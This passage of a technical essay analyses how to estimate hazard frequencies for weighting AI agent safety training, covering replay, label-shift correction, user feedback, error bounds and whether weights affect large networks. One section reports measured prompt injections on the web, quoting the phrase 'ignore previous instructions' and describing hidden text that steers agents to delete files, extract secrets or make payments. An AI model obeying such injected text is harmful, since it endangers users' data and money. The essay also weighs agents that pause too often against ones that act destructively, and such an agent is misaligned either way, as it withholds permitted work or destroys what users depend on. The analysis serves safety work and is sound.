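The replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that their software for generating replies differed from the production system, a difference they have since addressed. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

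Only this remaining error is relevant to the frequency of situations, and the connection is indirect. If p(s) is the share of contexts in stratum s and f(s) is GPT-5.4's chance of misbehaving there, the comparison of contexts measures

Σ p₅.₂(s) · f(s) / Σ p₅.₄(s) · f(s)

If the misbehaviour occurs in only one stratum, f(s) cancels and the result is the ratio of the two situation frequencies. If it occurs in several, opposite changes in frequency can offset each other. Suppose one hazardous situation falls from 4 to 1 per 10,000 conversations while another rises from 1 to 4, and the model misbehaves equally often in both. The ratio is 1, as it would be if nothing had changed, but the old training weight would be too high by a factor of four for the first situation and too low by the same factor for the second.

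The factor of 2.5 also comes from chat, where people used the two models in similar ways. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method is robust to step changes in what a model can do. For agents, they replayed internal coding sessions and found that GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates were close to its real ones. That comparison tests the replay environment, but not how employees' requests changed when GPT-5.5 arrived.

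Replay can still help with hazards that an agent creates for itself. In the earlier example, maintenance tasks made up 2% of the old agent's work, and it fetched broad credentials in 10% of them, so 0.2% of all tasks reached the dangerous state. A developer could run the new agent on 1,000 logged maintenance tasks in a sandbox. If it fetched the credentials in 300 of them, the forecast would rise to 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6%. The replay would have to start from the user's request, because a context from halfway through the session already includes the old agent's choices. It would also miss any change in how often users ask for maintenance. If maintenance doubled to 4% of tasks, the true figure would be 1.2%.

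Counting situations in the replay also works when failures are too rare to count. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If hazardous situations make up 1 in 10,000 tasks and an agent fails in 1% of them, it fails once per million tasks. Those failures would be too rare to measure, but 200,000 replayed tasks would include about 20 of the situations.

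### Choosing how far back to look

A long stretch of logs contains more hazards and averages out seasonal changes, but the oldest logs may record kinds of use that have since stopped. Williams and colleagues chose long windows, such as 11 December to 31 January for GPT-5.2 conversations. They measured GPT-5.4's real rates from 12 March, almost six weeks after that window closed.

They later concluded that more recent data might have been better. The typical behaviour's rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may have caused some of that weekly variation, so it may not all come from users. For the behaviours that varied most, the change between models was larger.

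The best window depends on how rare the hazard is. Suppose the logs contain n hazards a week, their frequency grows by a fraction g each week, and the developer averages over the last k weeks to estimate the current frequency. The relative sampling error is about 1/√(nk). Because the average log is k/2 weeks old, the estimate is also too low by about gk/2. The total squared error is

1/(nk) + (gk/2)²

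and it is smallest when k = (2/(n·g²))^(1/3). With 10 hazards a week and growth of 3% a week, the best window is about 6 weeks, with a typical error of 16%. One week of logs would give 32% and half a year about 40%. For a more common situation with 1,000 cases a week, the best window is less than 10 days. A developer who uses one window for every stratum will therefore have too few cases for the rarest hazards or out-of-date figures for the common ones.

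This calculation no longer works after a sudden change, such as the switch to auto mode. Logs from before the switch record use of a different product, so the developer may have to treat them as weaker evidence even if they are recent.

### Updating the estimate after launch

Once the new agent is in use, the developer can revise the estimate without labelling a large new sample. The standard methods assume label shift (also called target shift), in which the frequencies of the strata change but the situations within each stratum look the same as before.

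Here are the results of an invented detector on the old agent's tasks, 1% of which were hazardous:

| | Hazardous | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.80% | 0.99% | 1.79% |
| Not flagged | 0.20% | 98.01% | 98.21% |

After launch, the detector flags 2.58% of tasks. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, find the factor by which each stratum's frequency must have changed to produce the new totals. With w₁ for hazardous tasks and w₀ for harmless ones,

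0.0080·w₁ + 0.0099·w₀ = 0.0258

0.0020·w₁ + 0.9801·w₀ = 0.9742

The solution is w₁ = 2 and w₀ = 0.99, so hazards have doubled to 2% of tasks. If hazards make up 20% of the training mix, their weight should rise from 0.05 to 0.10. With two strata, this method gives the same answer as the Rogan–Gladen correction. Each additional stratum adds an equation, and the detector must sort tasks into the strata well enough for the equations to have a stable solution.

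Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) proposed a method for detectors that give a probability instead of a yes or no, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. It is a form of expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two calculations. Let c be the detector's probability that a task is hazardous, calibrated on the old traffic, π₀ the old frequency and π the current guess at the new one. The method first adjusts each task's probability for the new frequency,

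h = c·(π/π₀) / [c·(π/π₀) + (1 − c)·(1 − π)/(1 − π₀)]

and then takes the average of h over all the new tasks as the next guess. In the example, a flagged task had a 44.7% chance of being hazardous and an unflagged one 0.2%. Starting from π = 1%, the guesses are 1.35%, 1.62%, 1.79% and 1.89%, and they approach 2%. A detector that gives finer probabilities provides more information than the flagged share alone, but only if it is well calibrated.

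Both methods fail if hazards start to look different. Suppose hazards have doubled to 2%, but the new agent's users describe risky deletions in unfamiliar ways, and the detector catches only 40% of them instead of 80%. It then flags 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 1.78% of tasks, almost the same as before launch. Both methods still estimate the hazard frequency at about 1%, so the developer leaves the weight at half its proper value.

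A developer can partly test the label shift assumption with a detector that has several score levels. If the assumption holds, the new score distribution must be a mix of the old distributions for hazardous and harmless tasks, so the assumption is false if no mix fits. A detector with only two levels provides almost no test, because some mix will fit nearly any share of flagged tasks. For a hazard that occurs in 1 in 10,000 tasks, a small change in harmless traffic will affect the scores more than the hazard does, so the developer still has to audit a sample of flagged and unflagged tasks.

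The developer must also decide how much weight to give the old logs relative to the new audit. Suppose the old logs contain 100 hazards in a million tasks, and an audit of 40,000 tasks from the new agent finds 12. Pooling them gives 112 in 1,040,000, or about 1.1 in 10,000, which largely hides the audit's evidence that the frequency has tripled. If the developer counts the old logs as only 40,000 tasks with 4 hazards, the combined estimate is 16 in 80,000, or 2 in 10,000. The size of this discount depends on the developer's judgement of how different the two deployments are, and it should be larger after a big change in permissions than after a minor update.

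### When users respond to a safer agent

Training can also change how an agent is used, since people give riskier work to an agent they trust. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of dangerous deletion requests, and these requests make up 1 in 10,000 tasks. Better training cuts the failure rate to 0.25%, and users respond by sending four times as many such requests. These failures still occur once per million tasks, so a developer who tracks only failures will see no change, although the training weight for these requests should now be four times as large.

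Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study such feedback in *Performative Prediction*. In their framework, the data distribution depends on the deployed model, so the developer's p becomes p(s; π), where π is the agent's policy. They call a model performatively stable if it is optimal for the data its own deployment produces. For training weights, stability means that the frequencies used to set the weights match those the resulting agent encounters in use.

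Repeated retraining may or may not bring the weights into line with the frequencies that result from using them. Suppose a more capable agent doubles the frequency of dangerous deletion requests. The developer raises the weight to match, the next version handles the requests better, and users send more of them. If each doubling of the frequency used to set the weights raises the next frequency by 41% (a factor of √2), the frequencies in successive releases are 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7 times the original, eventually settling at 4. If each doubling instead doubles the next frequency, the sequence is 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the weights are always out of date. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is suitably well behaved. They also show that a stable model need not be the best one available when each model's effect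 on the data is taken into account.

Nobody appears to have measured how strongly users of coding agents respond to safety. Anthropic's figures are consistent with some response. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But staff may have intervened less because less went wrong. Anthropic believes models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, trust could keep growing, and hazard frequencies could rise, without any new model.

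### Prompt injection on the open web

Attackers respond to agents too, and prompt injection was the hazard with the best outside measurements in 2026. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news stories. Fewer than half of the matches were real injections. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 of every million pages.

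Most of these would not create a hazardous situation. The team added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers and sorted all 15,387 injections by purpose. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. Thousands of other injections were meant to protect personal data or expose bots, while 157 were meant to trigger commands such as deleting files or database tables, and 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions. These last two kinds appeared on about 1.3% of the affected pages. If the share is the same in Common Crawl, about 1 page in 10 million contains one.

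An agent that opened 20 random pages per task would encounter an injection of any kind in about 160 of every million tasks, and a destructive or secret-seeking one in only about 2. If injections made up 20% of training tasks, their weight would be about 0.0008 counting all injections and 0.00001 counting only destructive or secret-seeking ones.

However, agents do not open pages at random. The 9,676 pages were on only 285 hosts, so an agent that often uses one of those sites could encounter injections every day, while most agents would never see them. About half of the injections in the combined collection were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser does not display. An agent whose browsing tool passes on only visible text would not receive these injections.

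The agent's permissions also determine which injections are dangerous. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a page, found by the security company Forcepoint, that contained a complete PayPal transaction with instructions for agents able to make payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, another security company, found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These pages cannot make an agent pay if the agent has no means of payment. If a developer gives it a payment tool, the pages become hazards, even though the web has not changed.

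The frequency also seems to be rising. Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl, which leaves out most social media, and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. If that growth continued, the number would triple in a year, but Google reports only the relative change over three months. The attacks it found showed little sophistication. Google expects them to become more common and more sophisticated because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

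Coding agents often work in software projects rather than on the open web. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) studies hidden text addressed to AI agents in GitHub issues, comments, README files and proposed code changes. It separates attacks from hidden text that projects use to coordinate their own agents. A developer who counted both as hostile would overestimate how common attacks are.

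A safer agent might attract fewer attacks, because attacking it is no longer worthwhile, or it might attract new kinds. Security tests with a fixed set of attacks cannot show which will happen. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed, but the testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Attackers who study the new models may write quite different instructions.

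Such a change would also affect the web counts, because Google and Khodayari and colleagues both began with known phrases. If attackers stopped writing "ignore previous instructions", the measured frequency would fall even if agents met as many hostile pages as before. A developer would notice this only by reviewing some of the pages its agents open that contain none of the known phrases.

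## How errors in the estimates bias the trained agent

Weights based on an estimated frequency p̂ train the agent for a world in which hazards occur at that frequency. Let R(s) be the agent's expected return in stratum s, meaning its average total reward on tasks of that kind. The estimated weight is p̂(s)/q(s), so the training share q(s) cancels, and the developer maximises Σ p̂(s) · R(s) instead of Σ p(s) · R(s). The objective is therefore off by

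Σ [p̂(s) − p(s)] · R(s)

The number of training tasks does not appear in this expression. A developer who trains on ten times as many tasks will measure each R(s) more precisely but will still multiply it by the same wrong p̂(s), so reducing the error requires better evidence about deployment.

A wrong objective does no harm unless it changes which behaviour scores best. Let R*(s) be the return of the best policy under the true frequencies and R̂(s) the return of the best policy under the estimated ones. The average return lost in deployment is at most

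Σ [p(s) − p̂(s)] · [R*(s) − R̂(s)]

An agent that recognises every hazard can pause in the hazardous stratum and go ahead in the ordinary one. That policy is best in both strata, so errors in the estimates cause no loss as long as both weights stay positive. The estimates matter when the agent cannot tell the strata apart and has to compromise.

Misestimating the mix of hazards can also teach the agent the wrong action, even if the estimate of their total frequency is right. Suppose 4 in 10,000 tasks involve an emergency in a production database. In one of them, acting at once would delete customer records. In the other three, a faulty job is already overwriting records, and waiting would destroy them. The agent can't tell these cases apart, and each wrong choice causes a loss of 1,000. Acting gives an average loss of 0.1 per task and waiting gives 0.3, so the agent should act. If the developer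 instead estimates that acting is wrong in three cases and waiting is wrong in one, the total is unchanged, but the agent learns to wait and its average loss is three times as large.

### When the agent pauses too often or too rarely

Most requests contain some evidence of whether they are dangerous, such as a table name that suggests live billing data. Let L be how many times more likely this cue is in a dangerous request than in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after seeing the cue are L · p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of danger before seeing it.

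Suppose going ahead gains 1 if the request is safe and costs 1,000 if it is dangerous, while pausing to ask gains nothing. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if the odds of danger are below 1 to 1,000, so the agent should pause when

L > (1 − p) / (1,000 · p)

If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the threshold is about 10. The table shows what happens if the developer trains the agent with a different rate:

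| Rate used in training | Agent pauses when L exceeds | Cue of 3 | Cue of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (ten times too high) | 1 | Pauses, losing 0.7 | Pauses |
| 1 in 10,000 (correct) | 10 | Goes ahead | Pauses |
| 1 in 100,000 (ten times too low) | 100 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, losing 2.0 |

The losses follow from the true rate, at which going ahead is worth about 1 − L/10 per request, where L is the value of the cue. An agent that pauses at a cue of 3 gives up a gain of 0.7, and an agent that goes ahead at a cue of 30 loses an average of 2. When the evidence is clear, all three agents behave identically, going ahead at a cue of 0.5 and pausing at a cue of 500.

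The underestimate adds more loss per affected request, but strong cues are also rarer. L always averages 1 over safe requests, so a cue with L = 30 can appear in at most 1 in 30 of them, while a cue with L = 3 can appear in up to a third. An agent that never paused would lose 1,000/10,000 = 0.1 per task to deletions, and a tenfold underestimate can add at most 0.09 per task. A tenfold overestimate can add nearly 0.9 per task if most requests contain almost no useful evidence, because the agent then pauses on nearly all of them. This comparison depends on the assumed loss of 1,000 per deletion. If the true loss is 10,000, never pausing loses as much as always pausing.

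### How separate errors combine

Suppose detector errors could put the estimate off by a factor of 2 in either direction, users missing from the logs by a factor of 3, and changes in use with the new agent by a factor of 1.5. If all three errors go the same way, the estimate is off by a factor of 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9. If they are independent, they will usually cancel in part, and the developer can combine their logarithms as independent random errors:

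√[(ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)²] ≈ 1.36, and e^1.36 ≈ 3.9

In the deletion example, a factor of 3.9 puts the agent's threshold between 2.6 and 39, and a factor of 9 puts it between 1.1 and 90.

The combined error depends mostly on the largest individual error. Eliminating the factor of 1.5 would reduce the combined factor from 3.9 to only 3.7, while eliminating the factor of 3 would reduce it to 2.2. In this example, a panel of the missing users would help more than a more accurate forecast of how use will change.

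Independence is a strong assumption, because one event can cause several errors. For example, a new group of enterprise customers might be missing from the logs, write commands that the detector misreads, and use the new agent differently than other customers do. False alarms also add to the count instead of multiplying it, so a multiplicative factor may describe them poorly. In the earlier example, a rise in the false positive rate from 0.4% to 0.5% made the estimate 13 times too high without any other error.

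### What theory says about estimated weights

Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, analysed how much accuracy a model loses when its weights are estimates. They call a learning algorithm distributionally stable if a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the model's error on any example. If β measures the algorithm's sensitivity and d is the distance between the exact and estimated weights,

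|error with exact weights − error with estimated weights| ≤ β · d

For weights estimated by counting, the bound is roughly proportional to √(log m′ / n₀), where m′ is the number of distinct training examples and n₀ is the number of times the rarest of them appears in the deployment sample. More training data can't shrink the bound, since m′ appears only in the numerator. To halve it, a developer with 10 logged hazards would need about 40, however many ordinary tasks the logs contain.

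The proof covers kernel methods with regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions, and β grows as the penalty weakens. It also assumes the training examples are a subset of the deployment sample, but developers write many hazardous tasks themselves. The result therefore gives no numerical guarantee for a language-model agent, though it shows which count matters most.

Cortes and colleagues also tested estimated weights on deliberately biased samples from nine regression datasets. One method was to count examples within the leaves of a decision tree, much as an agent developer would count within strata. The weights from counting reduced the error on all nine datasets, while kernel mean matching reduced it on only five. Exact weights did better than counting on seven datasets, and on those, counting achieved 23% to 91% of the possible improvement. The researchers chose biases that left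 a lot to correct, so typical gains would probably be smaller.

Exact weights still leave sampling error. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, assume that the weights are known and bound how far a model's true error can exceed its weighted training error. For a model chosen in advance, the main term is

√(2 · E[w²] · ln(1/δ) / m)

where m is the number of training examples, E[w²] is the average squared weight, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. This error does shrink with more training data. With hazards at 20% of training and 1 in 10,000 in deployment, E[w²] is only about 1.25, so exact weights would add little sampling error.

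Weighting can fail badly when the training data cover too narrow a range. In one case, the spread of each training cluster was 0.3 times that of its deployment counterpart, and the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 examples and exact weights. Learning succeeded when the ratio was 0.75.

Kimura and Hino report a two-term bound on the squared error of weights calculated from a detector's flags after launch. One term shrinks as the developer labels more examples from the original distribution, and the other shrinks only with more data from the new deployment. Both terms are divided by λ², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the detector's table of results. This eigenvalue is close to zero if hazards are rare or the detector is weak. For the post-launch detector described earlier, λ is about 0.008, so dividing by λ² multiplies both terms by about 16,000.

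### Correcting the weights with a second model

A doubly robust estimate uses a second model to reduce the damage from wrong weights. This model predicts the return on each task. Let g(s) be its average prediction in stratum s. The developer averages the predictions over the deployment logs, then uses the weighted training tasks to correct them:

Σ p(s) · g(s) + Σ q(s) · ŵ(s) · [R(s) − g(s)]

The developer does not need to know p(s) for the first sum, because the logs already contain each kind of task at its natural frequency. Substituting ŵ = p̂/q shows that the remaining error is

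Σ [p̂(s) − p(s)] · [R(s) − g(s)]

The errors in the weights and the predictions multiply, so the estimate is correct if either the weights or the predictions are correct. Suppose the developer estimates 3 hazards in 10,000 tasks when the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and an agent that goes ahead loses 1,000 on each hazard. Ordinary weighting then gets the average return wrong by about 0.0002 × 1,000 = 0.2 per task. Adding a predicted loss that is within 10% of the true loss reduces the error to at most about 0.02.

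*Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, 2023) develops a method of this kind for regression. It requires inputs to relate to outcomes in the same way in training and deployment, and the density ratio never to exceed a fixed limit. The method fits the weights and predictions on one half of the data, applies them to the other half, then swaps the halves. For the paper's strongest result, the product of the errors in the weight and prediction models must shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of examples n grows.

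In one simulation, Kato and colleagues fitted a straight-line model to curved data. The mean squared error was 7.3 without weights, 3.8 with ordinary weights and 3.1 with the doubly robust method. When they used a model of the right form, the doubly robust method was slightly worse than no weighting, with an error of 1.08 compared with 1.01. A flexible regression without weights had an error of 1.03. They attribute most of the improvement to the flexible model inside their estimator, so the gain might be small for a language model, which is already flexible.

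To use the method in agent training, the developer would need a predictor of the current agent's return on logged tasks that is accurate on hazards in particular. The agent changes with every update, so the developer would have to keep refitting the predictor. Each update also requires information about how the return would change if the agent behaved differently, which an average score doesn't provide. The developer could measure this by running the agent on reconstructed logged tasks, but the logs may contain too few hazards for a precise estimate. The method looks more practical for evaluating a finished agent.

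### Choosing a weight when the frequency is uncertain

Developers often stabilise importance weights by clipping them. A cap on large weights leaves the hazard weight of 0.0005 unchanged, but a minimum weight can make it much too large. Setting a stratum's weight to c has the same effect as setting its estimated frequency to c · q, where q is its share of training tasks. If hazards make up 20% of training, a minimum of 0.01 would train the agent as if 20 in 10,000 tasks were hazardous, instead of 1 in 10,000.

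Kimura and Hino describe two gentler adjustments that make the weights more stable but introduce some bias. The first raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of ½, the agent would train as if about 50 in 10,000 tasks were hazardous. The second divides p by a blend of p and q. With an equal blend, the agent would train as if a little over 2 in 10,000 tasks were hazardous. Since oversampling hazards doesn't make the weights unstable, either adjustment would introduce bias for very little benefit.

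Suppose the developer believes that the true rate lies somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Here is how four rules for choosing a single value would affect requests that all contain the same cue:

| Rule | Hazards per 10,000 tasks | Agent pauses when L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Use the middle of the range on a log scale | 1 | 10 |
| Use the average rate | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Minimise the largest regret | 5.1 | 2.0 |
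| Maximise the worst-case return | 10 | 1 |

The expected return is linear in p, so a developer who can assign probabilities to the possible rates should use their probability-weighted average. The average of 2.2 assumes the rate is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on a log scale. It is higher than the middle value because the true rate can be above the middle value by much more, in absolute terms, than it can be below it.

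Regret is how much less the agent gets than the best it could have got if it had known the true rate. With a cue of 3, going ahead has a regret of 2 if the rate is 1 in 1,000, while pausing has a regret of 0.97 if the rate is 1 in 100,000, so pausing minimises the largest regret.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) compares this rule with minimising the worst-case loss. Some conditions are harder than others whatever the model does, and a worst-case rule can concentrate on those. Subtracting the best achievable loss under each set of conditions makes the comparison between them fairer.

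In reinforcement learning, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately minimising the largest expected regret is sufficient and necessary for a policy to withstand every possible shift in the distribution of tasks. This guarantee needs no estimate of p. But if p could be anything from 0% to 100%, going ahead could have a regret of 1,000, compared with 1 for pausing, so the agent would pause on almost every request that it couldn't prove safe. Restricting p to an interval avoids this, but the guarantee then covers only rates inside the interval.

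The minimax rule also depends heavily on the interval's upper limit, which is often the least certain figure. An audit that finds no hazards still leaves an upper limit of about 3/N, so a smaller audit produces a more cautious agent even if the hazard is equally rare. The average rate is a better choice when the developer has evidence about which rates in the interval are likely, while minimax regret is more useful when the developer trusts only the interval's limits.

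### Whether weights affect large networks

All these corrections assume that weights change what a network learns. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect can disappear. They trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

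Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it no longer has to accept errors on some examples to avoid errors on others. Further training with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, mainly makes it more confident. In simpler networks, theory shows that the boundary between the classes moves to where the margin, its distance from the nearest examples, is widest, so its position depends on where the examples are and not on their weights.

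In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of the effect. A project that repeated some of the experiments, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang and Chatterji (2021) attribute the effect to the loss function rather than the size of the network. Cross-entropy falls exponentially once the network classifies an example correctly by a comfortable margin. They show that importance weights still influence the trained network if the loss falls more slowly, as a polynomial.

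*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) illustrates the difference by training models on six images of handwritten digits for 10 million passes through the data. The gap between the weighted and unweighted models' parameters settled at about 0.06 with the exponential type of loss, but exceeded 0.22 and was still growing with the polynomial type.

Agent training usually stops much earlier than these experiments did. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. The effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes over the training data to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. A penalty on large parameters also preserved some of the weights' effect. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weighting when developers retrain only a network's last layer, which may leave too few adjustable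 parameters to fit every example. The same may be true when a developer trains only a small part of an agent's model.

If training stops early, the agent may also not have learned to handle hazards with tiny weights. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With extra weight on the rare digits, the network had improved on all four by about step 70. Without it, the network did not separate the two rare kinds until step 183. Their simplified model predicts that weights change how soon a network learns each distinction but not the solution it eventually reaches.

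With a weight of 0.0005, an agent could therefore finish training having barely learned to recognise even obvious hazards. A developer might avoid this by training first on the unweighted mix, so that the agent learns to recognise hazards, and then applying the weights to set how readily it pauses. None of these studies tested such a schedule or trained an agent by reinforcement learning.

Weights could lose their effect even on the ambiguous deletion request, although no agent can be right about both versions of an identical request. Byrd and Lipton found that weights still had little effect after they mislabelled 5% of the training images, because the network could memorise the exceptions. An agent that sees the same 2,000 synthetic hazards many times could likewise memorise the file names that distinguish them, though training on fresh tasks makes this harder.

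The way reinforcement learning scales rewards can also distort the effect of the weights. Some methods compare several attempts at the same task and rescale their scores to a standard spread. A deletion with a penalty of 1,000 then affects training no more than one with a penalty of 1. Even with correct frequency weights, the agent in the deletion example would pause only if a cue were about 10,000 times more likely when there is danger than when there isn't, instead of 10 times. A developer who uses such a method has to apply the penalty after the rescaling, for example by including it in the weight.

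To test whether errors in the estimated frequency matter in practice, the developer could train copies of the agent at assumed frequencies of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, then compare how often each copy pauses on the same held-out requests. A better estimate would help most on tasks where the copies behave differently. If they never differ, either the evidence in the requests is clear or the weights have no effect. Testing the copies on deliberately ambiguous requests would distinguish these explanations.

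The comparison also needs several training runs at each frequency. In Byrd and Lipton's main experiment, after a majority vote over nine runs for each weight, networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images. Single runs with the same weight but different random starting points agreed on only 78%. A developer who trained one copy at each frequency could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the weights.

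### Whether to leave hazards over-weighted

Some developers may prefer not to correct the frequency, because a wiped database is much worse than an unnecessary question. As the first deletion example showed, an unweighted mix with 20% hazards multiplies the penalty for a deletion by 2,000. That mix also underweights ordinary tasks, so relative to them the penalty is multiplied by about 2,500.

A stated penalty of 1,000 then has the effect of a penalty of 2.5 million, a multiplier of 2,500. The agent will pause unless the evidence is at least 250 times more likely under a safe request than under a dangerous one. If the true frequency could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate, the multiplier could be anywhere from 250 to 25,000, so the developer doesn't know how much caution the training rewards.

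The multiplier also differs between hazards for reasons unrelated to how bad they are. In the earlier example, injections and boundary violations are equally common in training, but 95% of real hazards are injections. Because boundary violations are rarer in deployment, training multiplies the penalty for them by about 25,000, compared with about 1,300 for injections.

Over-weighting protects against some mistakes in the estimate. Users will complain about an agent that asks too many questions, and the developer can correct it after launch, but a deleted database may be unrecoverable. However, frequent questions can make each one less useful. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers approved 86% of the dangerous ones. If users approved dangerous commands at that rate whenever the agent paused, pausing would prevent only about 136 of the 1,000 lost to a dangerous deletion,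 and the correct threshold for the cue would rise from 10 to about 74. Users might do better with a specific question, such as which accounts to delete, than with a request to approve a command.

A developer who wants more caution can raise the penalty for a deletion instead, and that penalty stays the same when a new audit changes the estimate of p. An unweighted mix also in effect sets a penalty for losing a database, but that penalty changes whenever the developer adds hazardous tasks to the training set.
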